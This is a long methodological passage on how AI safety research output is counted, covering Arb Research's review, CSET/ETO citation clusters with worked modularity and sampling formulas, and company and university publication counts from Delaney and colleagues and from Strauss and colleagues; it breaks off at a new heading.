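| Better training data | 24 | Synthetic data (8) |
| Safety by construction | 13 | Brain-like AI (6) |

Interpretability and evaluations make up half of the total. Noise and outliers, the most common risk in the systematic review, has no separate agenda. The two reviews cover different years and use different definitions and sources, so the contrast isn't due to sources alone.

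The table counts listings, not distinct papers. One project can appear under several agendas, and the red-teaming list gives two titles twice. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), labels the items "papers", though many are blog posts. The review heads each list "some outputs", so a short list may only mean that the reviewers, who spent about two hours on each entry, stopped early.

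Arb Research admits that its list mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. It tried to include earlier and less clearly defined work but says that it generally failed. Its staffing estimates also show that an area with more outputs can have fewer researchers. It estimates that more than 100 full-time researchers work on safeguards that run alongside a deployed model, such as filters for harmful requests, but lists only six outputs. For control, it estimates 5 to 50 researchers and lists 22 outputs.

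The review's totals for different years aren't comparable either. It had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research attributes the increase to a more thorough search and to growth in the field, which it estimates at around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links in 2024 would have become 360 in 2025, and the other 440 or so would come from the more thorough search.

Relying on language models also introduced errors. A commenter from one of the groups in the review reported that three of the group's outputs were listed under invented titles, although the links led to real work. Anyone reusing the data should open each link before counting the output.

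### How timing distorts a count

Databases add articles some time after publication, as ETO's warning about its latest two years suggests. Suppose an area grows from 100 papers one year to 150 the next, but the database has so far indexed only 60% of the second year's papers. The count falls from 100 to 90. Using the area's share of all AI papers helps only if the delay is about the same for all of them. If preprints enter the database faster than journal articles, areas that rely on preprints will seem to grow relative to others.

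Conferences have a different delay between research and publication. NeurIPS takes submissions in spring and meets in December, while AAAI, another large AI conference, meets early in the year and mostly presents work from the year before. A conference count for 2025 therefore mostly covers research done in 2024 and early 2025. Comparing it with forum posts from 2025 makes conference authors look slower to take up a topic than they were.

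A change in how papers are collected can look like a change in the field. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised to see the number of arXiv papers fall after 2019. They traced the fall to how they had gathered the papers, and they corrected the published dataset.

Keyword lists go out of date too. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller took their keywords from existing surveys, so papers that used only newer terms never reached the language model that made the final selection. New terms can spread quickly. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely, was a new agenda in the 2025 review and already had 17 listed outputs. The keyword "alignment" would catch some of these papers, but it also brought in papers about indexing sequences, which Arb Research had to remove. Arb also added "steerability" because some academics use that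 word instead of "alignment".

Searches that use current vocabulary can miss older work. The reviewers of the literature on safety cases added seven papers through a separate, targeted search. Several used older terms, and some were outside the databases' coverage.

### A checklist for judging a corpus

- **Match the source to the question.** A question about theory needs forum posts. One about evaluations or safeguards needs company documents, and a comparison of countries needs affiliations and some check on work in other languages.
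- **Find the denominator.** Proceedings and databases can support a claim about safety's share of AI research. A hand-collected list of links can't.
- **Read the search terms.** Check that they include old and new names for each area, and that a paper doesn't need the word "safety" to get in.
- **Check the end date.** Treat the last two years of a database as provisional, and don't use an old review to describe current priorities.
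- **Look for changes in effort.** If the researchers added sources or searched harder in later years, the totals don't measure growth.
- **Look for duplicates.** A preprint, its conference version and a blog post about it should count as one project, unless the study says otherwise.
- **Test the smallest area that matters.** List a dozen papers in that area from another source and see how many the corpus contains. If most are missing, the map can't show that the area is small.

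## Grouping papers by their citations

Citation clustering can find safety papers that don't use the usual keywords, because people who work on the same problem tend to cite the same earlier papers. CSET has clustered the whole of science this way, and Toner and Acharya searched the clusters for AI safety.

### How the clusters form

A clustering algorithm treats each paper as a point and each citation as a line joining two points. It looks for groups with many lines inside them and few lines leading out. The usual score for a grouping is its modularity:

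$$Q = \sum_{c} \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here *m* is the number of links in the whole network, *L* is the number of links inside cluster *c*, and *d* is the number of link ends attached to papers in *c*, so a link inside the cluster counts twice. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the cluster. The second is the share that would fall there by chance if each paper kept the same number of links but the links connected papers at random.

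Suppose that citations join every pair among three papers on adversarial examples, and every pair among three papers on training robots. One more citation joins the two groups, which makes seven links. With each group as its own cluster,

$$Q = 2 \times \left[ \frac{3}{7} - \left( \frac{7}{14} \right)^2 \right] \approx 0.36$$

Putting all six papers in one cluster gives a score of 0, and moving the adversarial paper with the outside citation into the robot cluster gives 0.12. The algorithm would therefore choose the two original groups.

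ETO, which maintains CSET's map, uses the Leiden algorithm to look for the grouping with the highest modularity. The algorithm involves chance, so two runs can put the same paper in different clusters. ETO runs it five times and discards any citation between papers that share a cluster in fewer than three runs. It then clusters the papers again using the remaining citations, breaks up clusters of fewer than 50 papers, and moves their papers to the larger clusters they are most strongly linked to.

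Under its current rules, ETO forms clusters only from papers that are more than 1,000 days old and both cite and are cited by at least one other paper, or that are more than four years old and cite at least ten others. It assigns the rest to those clusters afterwards. ETO last rebuilt the clusters in December 2025, so papers from after about March 2023 had no effect on their boundaries. This delay is a bigger problem in AI safety than in slower-moving fields. Emergent misalignment, which Arb Research listed as a new line of work in 2025, can't have its own cluster until its papers are old enough and ETO rebuilds the clusters. Until then, ETO puts them in the older clusters they have the strongest links with.

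A cluster isn't quite the same as a research area. Petrovich explains in *Science maps* that such maps measure how strongly publications are associated, not whether one topic is a kind of another, so they can't replace a classification scheme. Researchers cite work on the same subject, but they also cite their colleagues and people who write in the same language. An algorithm can't separate these reasons, so a person still has to examine the papers in each cluster and decide what it is about.

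### From keywords to eight clusters

Toner and Acharya still used keywords to identify the safety clusters. They took the keywords from three summaries of the field: DeepMind's 2018 list, Open Philanthropy's fellowship topics, and Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter's 2018 literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

| Area | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Robustness | adversarial learning, adversarial example, machine learning security, safe exploration, safety margin, error correction, graceful degradation, failsafe (in three spellings) |
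| Interpretability | interpretab\*, explainab\*, transparency |
| Reward learning | reward learning, value learning, imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning, scalable supervision, human feedback, specification gaming, wireheading, corrigibility |
| General | artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, AI alignment |

They then narrowed the map in three stages:

1. They kept clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least 50% were AI papers. This left 42.
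2. For each of the 42 they read 20 to 30 recent titles: the ten most cited papers, the ten with the most citation links inside the cluster, and up to ten review articles. They dropped 29 clusters that were mainly about something else, which left 13.
3. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13 and dropped every cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight, with 15,197 papers.

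The 5% threshold is deliberately low. A cluster of 1,000 papers made the list if 50 of them contained a keyword, which also brought in the other 950, even if they contained none. The resulting list was long and included many irrelevant clusters, such as some on correcting spelling and on electronic health records. The spelling papers were probably picked up by the term "error correction".

### What "plus or minus 10%" means

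Toner and Acharya give each relevance estimate a margin of 10 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. They don't print the sample size, but the standard formula gives it:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{E^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.1^2} \approx 96$$

*E* is the margin and *p* is the true share of relevant papers. Nobody knows *p* beforehand, so researchers usually assume 50%, which requires the largest sample. That means about 96 papers per cluster, and somewhat fewer in the smallest clusters. The check is practical because the required sample hardly grows with cluster size, so 13 clusters need about 1,250 abstracts at most.

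With 96 papers, the actual margin of error is narrower when the share is close to 0 or 100%. It would be about 4 points for the cluster on adversarial examples, where the estimate is 96%.

Any cut-off between 28% and 56% would have accepted the same eight clusters as the 40% cut-off did. The highest score among the five rejected clusters was 28%, and the lowest among the eight accepted ones was 56%, using the lower of two published figures.

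This margin covers only sampling error. It doesn't cover disagreement about which papers are relevant, and Toner and Acharya found relevance far harder to judge for interpretability than for robustness. The people who labelled articles for ETO's classifier agreed only 75% of the time, so a second reader could easily have changed some of these estimates by more than 10 points. The samples also included only papers with English titles and abstracts, so applying the results to whole clusters assumes that papers in Chinese and other languages were relevant just as often.

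### Correcting the totals for relevance

Multiplying each cluster's size by its relevance estimate gives the number of relevant papers it probably contains. In the table, data poisoning means tampering with training data so that a model learns the wrong thing. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers an objective that could have produced the behaviour it observes.

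| Area | Main content of the cluster | Papers | Relevant | Relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% | 4,230 |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoors | 967 | 82% | 793 |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine-learning systems | 781 | 79% | 617 |
| Interpretability | Making models easier to interpret, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% | 3,028 |
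| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% | 1,172 |
| Reward learning | Robots learning from people and working with them | 2,252 | 68% | 1,531 |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback, demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% | 1,095 or 757 |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% | 270 or 257 |

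The last two clusters each have two figures because the study's main table and appendix differ. The first of these clusters is 81% in the table and 56% in the appendix, and the second is 62% and 59%. Sampling error could explain the 3-point gap, but the 25-point gap is too large, because two separate samples of 96 papers would rarely differ by more than about 14 points by chance.

A change of definition probably doesn't explain the difference between the two tables. Toner and Acharya hesitated over learning from demonstrations, in which a robot watches a person do a task and tries to copy it, but finally counted it as reward learning. If they had revised the estimates after that decision, the figure for the largest reward-learning cluster should have changed too, because most of its papers are about demonstrations. Both tables give 68% for that cluster. One of the conflicting figures may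 be left over from a draft. Until someone repeats the sampling, it's safest to calculate the totals with each figure.

| Area | Unweighted | Weighted, main table | Weighted, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 (40%) | 5,640 (44%) | 5,640 (46%) |
| Interpretability | 5,004 (33%) | 4,200 (33%) | 4,200 (34%) |
| Reward learning | 4,039 (27%) | 2,896 (23%) | 2,545 (21%) |
| Total | 15,197 | 12,736 | 12,385 |

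(The shares in the last column add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

The correction doesn't change the order of the areas, but it widens the gaps between them. Robustness goes from about one and a half times the size of reward learning to about twice its size. About one in six of the 15,197 papers isn't relevant at all.

Whether papers about demonstrations are counted as relevant matters more than the conflicting percentages. They make up more than half of the largest reward-learning cluster. If they weren't counted, fewer than 18% of the cluster's papers would be relevant, and the whole cluster would fall below the cut-off. Reward learning would then lose 1,531 relevant papers, leaving fewer than 1,400.

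This correction accounts only for precision. Toner and Acharya have no figure for recall, so the weighted totals are estimates of how many relevant papers are in the eight clusters, and the number outside them is unknown.

### What the eight clusters contained

Adversarial examples dominated robustness research. One of the three robustness clusters was almost entirely about them and held 72% of the robustness papers, and the other two also contained some work on them. The three clusters had almost no papers before 2014. They began to grow around 2015, after two papers had introduced adversarial examples, and grew much faster from around 2017. One of those two papers, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier label a school bus as an ostrich.

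Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have drawn people away from related problems. That is possible, but their search may have exaggerated the imbalance. They left out "distributional shift" because the phrase appears in many parts of machine learning, but included "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning". A cluster on distributional shift would therefore have had trouble reaching the 42, so the study can't show that researchers neglected the topic.

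Reward learning fitted AI safety less well. All three of its clusters were about human-robot interaction. Toner and Acharya included the area because it bears on a real safety problem, the difficulty of specifying what a system should aim for. But they concluded that much of the research was done for other reasons, such as making robots respond better to individual users. The area's most cited paper was a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstrations, followed by two papers on inverse reinforcement learning from 2004 and 2000. The area grew more steadily than the others, perhaps because interest in robotics had been steadier than interest in deep learning.

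Readers who now think of human feedback as a way to train chatbots could badly misread this total, because the clusters come from a map that CSET replaced in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

The United States led in all three areas. China's output in the robustness clusters grew fast between 2018 and 2020 but was still clearly smaller than that of the United States. In interpretability, the European Union was a close second and China was much further behind. Toner and Acharya suggest, without testing it, that the EU's 2016 data protection law may have encouraged European work because people were debating whether it gave users a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

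They also compared the eight clusters with AI research as a whole. Nearly 2,000 clusters consisted mostly of AI papers, and these held over 1.9 million papers. The share for safety is

$$\frac{15{,}197}{1{,}900{,}000} \approx 0.8\%$$

or about 0.7% after the correction for relevance. The denominator includes a great deal of applied work. CSET's *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science* describes one cluster, between half and three quarters of it AI papers, on using neural networks to detect skin cancer. The numerator leaves out safety papers in every cluster but eight, which is one reason why ETO's later estimate is higher, at about 2%.

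### Where relevant papers got lost

All five clusters that failed the 40% test were on the interpretability list. Their relevance estimates still allow a rough count of what the study left out.

| Main content of the rejected cluster | Papers | Relevant | Relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data visualisation and interactive tools, with some interpretability | 864 | 28% | 242 |
| Language processing, including how models represent language | 548 | 16% | 88 |
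| Interaction between people and robots | 539 | 16% | 86 |
| No clear theme | 485 | 15% | 73 |
| Disentanglement (learning representations that match real-world concepts) | 339 | 12% | 41 |

The five rejected clusters contain about 530 relevant papers, so adding those papers would raise the interpretability total by about an eighth, from 4,200 to 4,730. The estimates for two clusters, on disentangled representations and language, are especially uncertain. Disentangled representations are usually easier to interpret, but researchers often want them for other reasons. In the language cluster, Toner and Acharya had difficulty separating research on how models work from research on making them perform better. The other three clusters contain about 400 relevant papers. The total would therefore rise by only about 400 if none of the papers in the two uncertain clusters were counted, and by nearly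 1,300 if all of them were.

Another cluster, with 1,268 publications on the future and risks of AI, was removed before the 42 were tested because fewer than half of its publications were AI papers. Toner and Acharya judged 41% of the cluster's publications relevant, which would have just passed the last test. Its most cited works include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The main count therefore leaves out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which supplied many of the field's category names. Toner and Acharya describe the cluster in an appendix.

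A rule based on the share of AI papers in a cluster tends to exclude philosophical and strategic work. The share is also an estimate, and CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* recommends relying on it only in clusters where at least half the papers have a label, either "AI" or "not AI".

Adding the 530 papers and the 520 or so from the AI risk cluster brings the total to nearly 13,800, or 0.7% of 1.9 million, so the finding of "under 1%" still holds. Whether it would hold after a full search is less clear, because nobody sampled the 29 clusters that failed on titles alone or the many clusters in which fewer than 5% of papers used a keyword. Reaching 1% would take about 5,000 more relevant papers, or roughly three per cluster across the nearly 2,000 AI clusters.

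### Trustworthy AI on the same map

Toney and Probasco used a similar method for their 2023 study of trustworthy AI. Their 13 terms from the US government's risk framework, which include "safety", "fairness", "privacy" and "robustness", matched 322,209 AI papers from 2010 to 2021. That was 14% of all AI papers in CSET's collection. Many of the matches had nothing to do with trustworthy AI. For instance, "safety" matched papers on using AI to check whether cyclists were wearing helmets.

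Toney and Probasco used this flawed set only to locate clusters. In 18 clusters, at least 25% of the papers contained one of the terms. They read the titles of the most central papers in each and found them all relevant. They didn't sample the rest, so readers can't correct for irrelevant papers in these clusters as they can with the 2022 study.

Six of the 18 clusters are about attacks, three of them on systems that recognise faces or irises. Others cover explaining, testing and watermarking neural networks, estimating a model's uncertainty, gender bias in language processing, and fairness. Several concern privacy, including federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. ETO counted 29,858 articles in the clusters over five years, about twice the 2022 total, but much of this is work that Toner and Acharya weren't looking for.

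The two studies overlap on robustness and interpretability. Toner and Acharya listed the closest match on the rebuilt map for each of their clusters. The 18 include the matches for all three robustness clusters and the larger interpretability cluster, but none of the matches for the reward-learning clusters. This is at least partly because the government framework's list has no term for learning what people want.

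The later study also shows how clusters can find relevant papers that a keyword search would miss. Only half the papers in its cluster on adversarial attacks contained any of the 13 terms. Toner and Acharya had judged 96% of the papers in that cluster's predecessor relevant to robustness. If that share still held, a search for the 13 terms would have missed nearly half of the cluster's relevant papers, even though the search is broad enough to match one AI paper in seven.

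The method works better for some topics than others. Toney and Probasco counted how many clusters contained at least one AI paper with each term. "Reliability" appeared in 15,103 clusters, "safety" in 9,120 and "robustness" in 8,758, compared with 958 for "fairness" and 608 for "accountability". They take this to mean that reliability, safety and robustness are general concerns across AI research, while fairness is more specialised. Some of the difference must come from word frequency, because a more common word will appear in more clusters even if its papers are no more scattered. A topic is easy to find as a cluster if its researchers mostly cite one another, as they did with adversarial examples, but not if people study it as a side issue in hundreds of applications. When a cluster map has more papers on one area than another, the difference may therefore reflect how closely the researchers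 cite one another as well as how much they publish. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* acknowledges that citation clusters don't correspond neatly to topics and vary in how well they work for literature searches.

### Three rebuilt maps

CSET rebuilt its map in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had chosen their clusters but before they published. The eight original clusters no longer exist, and their closest matches on the new map are only similar. The contents can change a lot. For example, one rejected cluster mixed a little interpretability research with papers on negotiation and English classes. Toner and Acharya could find no theme in it and judged 15% of it relevant. Its closest match on the new map is about explaining the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents and is one of the 18 trustworthy-AI clusters.

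Two more rebuilds have followed. The first left just over 85,000 clusters (CSET, 2023). ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* describes the second, in December 2025, which changed the clustering method. Papers on very different subjects had sometimes ended up in the same cluster because one cited the other, so the map now combines citations with the similarity of titles and abstracts.

| Map in use | Clusters | Links between papers | Safety-related clusters that CSET or ETO picked out |
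|---|---|---|---|
| Until August 2021 | Over 100,000 | Citations | Eight on robustness, interpretability and reward learning |
| August 2021 to late 2023 | Over 120,000 | Citations | 18 on trustworthy AI |
| Late 2023 to December 2025 | Over 85,000 | Citations | Data poisoning, fairness, explanation, gender bias, out-of-distribution detection, leaks of training data |
| Since December 2025 | About 91,000 | Citations and text | Security and safety of language models |

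The third row combines examples from ETO's overview of safety research and its *Red-hot topics in AI research*. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. It is part of the problem that Toner and Acharya's keywords left out, but a different search found a cluster on it.

Adding text should make clusters more coherent and help place papers that few people have cited yet. But it also makes the clusters depend partly on vocabulary, which citation clustering was meant to avoid. Papers that study the same problem under different names, such as "alignment" and "steerability", may be less likely to share a cluster.

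ETO warns that the new clusters don't correspond one to one with the old ones. The sources have also changed. The map behind the 2022 study drew on a large Chinese database, while the current one leaves out publications available only in China-based journals. Comparing a cluster's size in 2021 with its apparent successor's size in 2026 therefore can't measure growth, especially in China. Toner and Acharya's results are best read as a history of safety research up to about 2020, not as evidence of the current balance between robustness and interpretability.

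ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* covers part of the current map. It found eight clusters on both subjects that had at least 1,000 articles from the past five years and had grown faster than 90% of all clusters. The fastest growing was "Security and Safety of Language Models", which had grown faster than 99.97% of the clusters on the map over three years. "Detection and Analysis of AI-Generated Text" was a close second. The largest was "Privacy and Security in Federated Learning", with 5,020 articles in five years. Because the search was limited to cybersecurity, it doesn't show the size or growth of research on interpretability or reward learning.

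The map itself has an AI safety filter, which gives a broader list. ETO includes every cluster in which its classifier marks at least 10% of the past five years' articles as safety research. A cluster of 5,000 articles could qualify with 500 safety articles, so adding up the sizes of all the listed clusters would greatly overstate the field. Multiplying each cluster's size by its safety share first, as with Toner and Acharya's clusters, removes most of that excess. The classifier's errors remain, because the shares come from automatic labels and not from a person reading a sample of each cluster.

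## Counting the safety papers of AI companies

Counting the safety papers of AI companies has to start from authors and their employers, because an algorithm that clusters papers by their citations ignores who wrote them. The count also requires a rule for attributing papers that company researchers write with university colleagues.

### How Delaney and colleagues searched

Delaney and colleagues counted a paper as the work of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI if the company published it on its website or the first author listed the company as an affiliation. The paper also had to be dated between January 2022 and July 2024 and be relevant to safe AI development. They judged relevance from the title and abstract, and read further when unsure.

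They went through the posts on the company websites by hand and followed links to research. They also used a program to collect arXiv papers from the relevant dates that had certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies, then reviewed the results by hand. A paper that wasn't linked from its company's website could therefore be included only if it met both the title and first-author criteria.

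The first-author rule leaves out papers that a university researcher led with help from company staff. That makes sense for a study of what companies choose to work on, but it also drops projects that a company's senior researchers supervised. The study also needed a rule for Google DeepMind, because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, in April 2023. The study leaves out Google Brain's papers before the merger and counts the merged group's papers after it, so DeepMind's total could rise in 2023 without anyone doing more safety research.

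The team gave each paper a primary label based on its title and abstract. They then checked the labels with a language model and changed some of them.

### What the 80 papers were about

| Category | Papers | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Training on people's preferences, including when people struggle to judge the outputs |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Translating a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand |
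| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Keeping performance acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Testing for dangerous capabilities or harmful inclinations |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Measuring and reducing a system's tendency to gather power or resources |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Getting systems to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Safer alternatives to today's methods, such as systems with formal proofs |
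| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Deliberately building simple models with bad traits in order to study them |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Risks from interactions between AI systems |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Making a model less dangerous even if it is misaligned |

The first two categories hold 50 of the 80 papers, and the first four hold 69.

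The largest category mixes methods that companies already use in their chatbots, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, with much more speculative ones, such as iterated distillation and amplification. In the latter, a person works with many copies of a trusted AI system, and a new system learns to imitate the whole team. When Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the *IAPS* study on LessWrong, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, commented that the category included basically any paper about aligning a model after its initial training. If he is right, the count of 31 papers doesn't show how much the companies were doing about outputs that people can't judge, as opposed to making current chatbots more helpful.

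Delaney and colleagues used a much narrower rule for counting unlearning papers. They left out the companies' papers on removing information about particular people from a model, usually for privacy, because they thought this work was less relevant to large-scale risks. The two papers they counted therefore aren't the companies' whole output on unlearning.

The count for control was zero, but Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper by anyone, from Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, that explicitly presented its work as control. The zero is therefore almost no evidence of whether companies were avoiding the subject.

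Publication counts may understate robustness research more than research in any other area, because a company that explains how its model resists attacks might help attackers. Delaney and colleagues tried to allow for unpublished research by also analysing what the companies had incentives to study.

### A code error and a leftover number

The first version of the study reported 61 papers in eight categories and left three categories empty. Delaney and colleagues then found that faulty code had excluded relevant papers, all from the arXiv search. The corrected version, which they finished on 25 September 2024, has 80 papers in nine categories.

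The first version had therefore found at most 76% of the papers its own search rules should have returned, and one of the three categories it reported as empty should have contained at least one paper. A check against papers from outside the dataset could have caught the error, but rechecking the labels wouldn't have, because all 61 papers could have been labelled correctly. One LessWrong commenter also asked for a flow diagram, like those in systematic reviews, showing the steps at which papers were added or removed. Including the number of papers at each step would have made a sudden drop in arXiv papers easier to notice.

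The corrected table lists 19 papers on mechanistic interpretability, but the text still says that Anthropic produced 12 of "the 17 papers in this category", probably using the count from the first version. Anthropic's share was 71% by the old count and is now between 63% (12 of 19) and 74% (14 of 19), depending on how many of the two extra papers it produced. In either case, Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers in the dataset. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the category's size may reflect that company's values and history more than the incentives of AI companies in general.

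### What zero out of 80 can show

A statistician might put an interval around the zero for multi-agent safety. With the Wilson method, a common choice for small counts, the upper end of a 95% interval around zero is

$$p_{\text{upper}} = \frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{1.96^2}{80 + 1.96^2} \approx 4.6\%$$

where *n* is the number of papers and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If 4.6% of a large pool of company safety papers were about multi-agent safety, 80 papers drawn at random would include none of them only about 2% of the time. It's tempting to conclude that the true share is below 4.6%.

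But whether the search found a paper depended on its title, its first author and the company's website, so the 80 papers aren't a random sample. The wording of titles varies by topic. To explain the zero, Delaney and colleagues cite five pieces of DeepMind work on interactions between agents, four of them from within the study's dates. One, *Melting Pot 2.0*, is a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation, and its title contains none of the search terms. Others had a first author who worked elsewhere or weren't linked on DeepMind's website.

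Adding those four papers gives 4 out of 84, or 4.8%, which is already above the supposed upper limit. Some of the four would still fail the first-author rule, and not everyone would call all of them safety research. But they are only the papers that the study happened to mention.

A larger search of the same kind would narrow the interval but still miss *Melting Pot 2.0*. If it found no multi-agent papers among 800, the upper limit would be about 0.5%. The interval accounts only for sampling error, and a search method that misses a topic will keep missing it however many papers it returns.

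Bigger categories have gaps too. Conmy estimated that the dataset missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability from the period. He listed five papers and two blog posts, but said two of the papers should count only if interpretability was defined as broadly as human feedback. Oscar Delaney replied that neither search had found most of the papers, and that he wouldn't add them afterwards because that would treat the companies inconsistently.

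Delaney's refusal is reasonable in a comparison of companies, but the rule already treated them differently because it, in effect, let each company decide what counted as a paper. The dataset includes Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic calls them papers on its website. DeepMind's interpretability team posts progress updates on the Alignment Forum that Conmy considers comparable, but the dataset excludes them.

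Including all five of Conmy's papers would give interpretability 24 papers out of 85, or 28% of the total instead of 24%. Anthropic's share of the category would drop to between 50% and 58%. The ranking of the categories would stay the same, but interpretability would seem less like a project carried out largely by Anthropic.

### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, covers more institutions and a wider range of research. It includes work from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

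Strauss and colleagues first collected research on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" and "foundation model". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they added research from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, partly by reusing the data Delaney and colleagues had gathered. They included research blog posts but left out system cards. They didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and warn that they probably undercounted company research as a result.

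To find the safety and reliability papers, they kept those whose title or abstract contained at least one of a list of words including "safety", "bias", "evaluation", "testing" and "control". This removed about half of the papers. A language model then rejected most of the rest, leaving 1,178 out of 9,439, and put each one in a single category:

- testing and evaluation, which includes measuring performance
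- alignment, which includes making systems functional and helpful
- risks after deployment, such as addictive or manipulative products
- ethics and bias
- multi-agent and agentic safety (an agent is an AI system that acts with some autonomy)
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

They found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Ethics and bias were much more prominent in university research.

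The definitions account for some of this concentration. A paper on making a chatbot more helpful can count as alignment, and a benchmark of general performance can count as testing. Companies need both kinds of work to sell a product. The finding is therefore good evidence that companies publish research on how their models behave before release, but weaker evidence about how much effort they put into preventing serious harm.

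### Whole, fractional and citation-weighted counting

Many of these papers have authors at several institutions. Strauss and colleagues report whole papers in one table but use fractional counting for most of their analysis, which gives each institution credit in proportion to its authors:

$$\text{credit}_i = \sum_p \frac{a_{ip}}{A_p} \qquad\qquad \text{citation credit}_i = \sum_p c_p \, \frac{a_{ip}}{A_p}$$

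Here *a* is the number of paper *p*'s authors who work at institution *i*, *A* is the paper's total number of authors, and *c* is its citation count.

Which organization ranks first can depend on the counting method. Suppose one paper has 200 citations and four authors: two at Anthropic, one at Stanford and one at a university outside the study. Another has 10 citations and a single author, at Stanford.

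| Counting method | Anthropic | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Citation-weighted, fractional | 100 | 60 |

Stanford has the most papers, and Anthropic has the most citations. Delaney and colleagues would count a paper written jointly with Anthropic as Anthropic's only if its first author worked there or the company put it on its website.

When an author has two employers, Strauss and colleagues credit the author to one of the 11 institutions in the study if possible, and otherwise to whichever affiliation appears first. For example, someone who works at both Stanford and a university outside the study counts entirely for Stanford. This rule slightly inflates the totals for the 11 institutions.

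Fractional counting reduces the companies' safety papers from 383 to 255 and the universities' from 795 to 438.

| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, whole | 383 | 795 |
| Other generative AI papers, whole | 2,157 | 6,104 |
| Safety share, whole | 15% | 12% |
| Safety papers, fractional | 255 | 438 |
| Other generative AI papers, fractional | 1,272 | 3,140 |
| Safety share, fractional | 17% | 12% |

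The study labels the rows for other papers "All Generative AI", but these rows must leave out the safety papers, because the four whole-paper counts add up to exactly 9,439, the study's total for all generative AI research. The fractional figures fit this reading too. For companies, adding the 255 in the safety row to the 1,272 in the other row gives 1,527, which is the total for companies elsewhere in the study. Dividing the safety figure by the "All Generative AI" figure therefore overstates the safety share, giving 20% for companies (255 / 1,272) and 14% for universities (438 / 3,140). A footnote in the study puts the shares at 16% and 12%.

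The company and university columns add up exactly to the overall total. But Strauss and colleagues found a little co-authorship between companies and universities, so some papers should belong in both columns. The total therefore seems to count at least some joint papers twice.

Citations change the picture far more than fractions do. These figures are for all generative AI research, with both papers and citations counted fractionally.

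| Institution | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| Six universities together | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

The companies have 30% of the papers and 60% of the citations. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities. The mix of topics doesn't seem to explain the companies' lead. In a regression that controlled for topic, a company paper had roughly a 9% chance of being among the 1% most cited, compared with no more than about 2% for a university paper.

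A few famous papers can dominate a citation count, so missing one can change the total substantially. The dataset has no citations for the paper in which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to follow instructions using human feedback. Strauss and colleagues noticed the gap and put the paper's citations at about 13,000. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by 73%, from 17,709 to about 30,700. Citation totals also favour older papers, because those from early 2025 had had little time to be cited.

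Commenters on LessWrong argued over whether most safety research comes from outside the leading companies. One thought so because 80 or 90 papers seemed few compared with everything on arXiv. Stein-Perlman questioned the inference, and Ryan Greenblatt replied that counting papers wasn't a good way to settle it. Later figures show that the six universities produced 1.7 times as many safety papers as the five companies, counted fractionally, but the companies' work attracted more attention, which makes the argument hard to resolve. Neither figure measures how much the research reduced any risk.

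### Research on AI products in use

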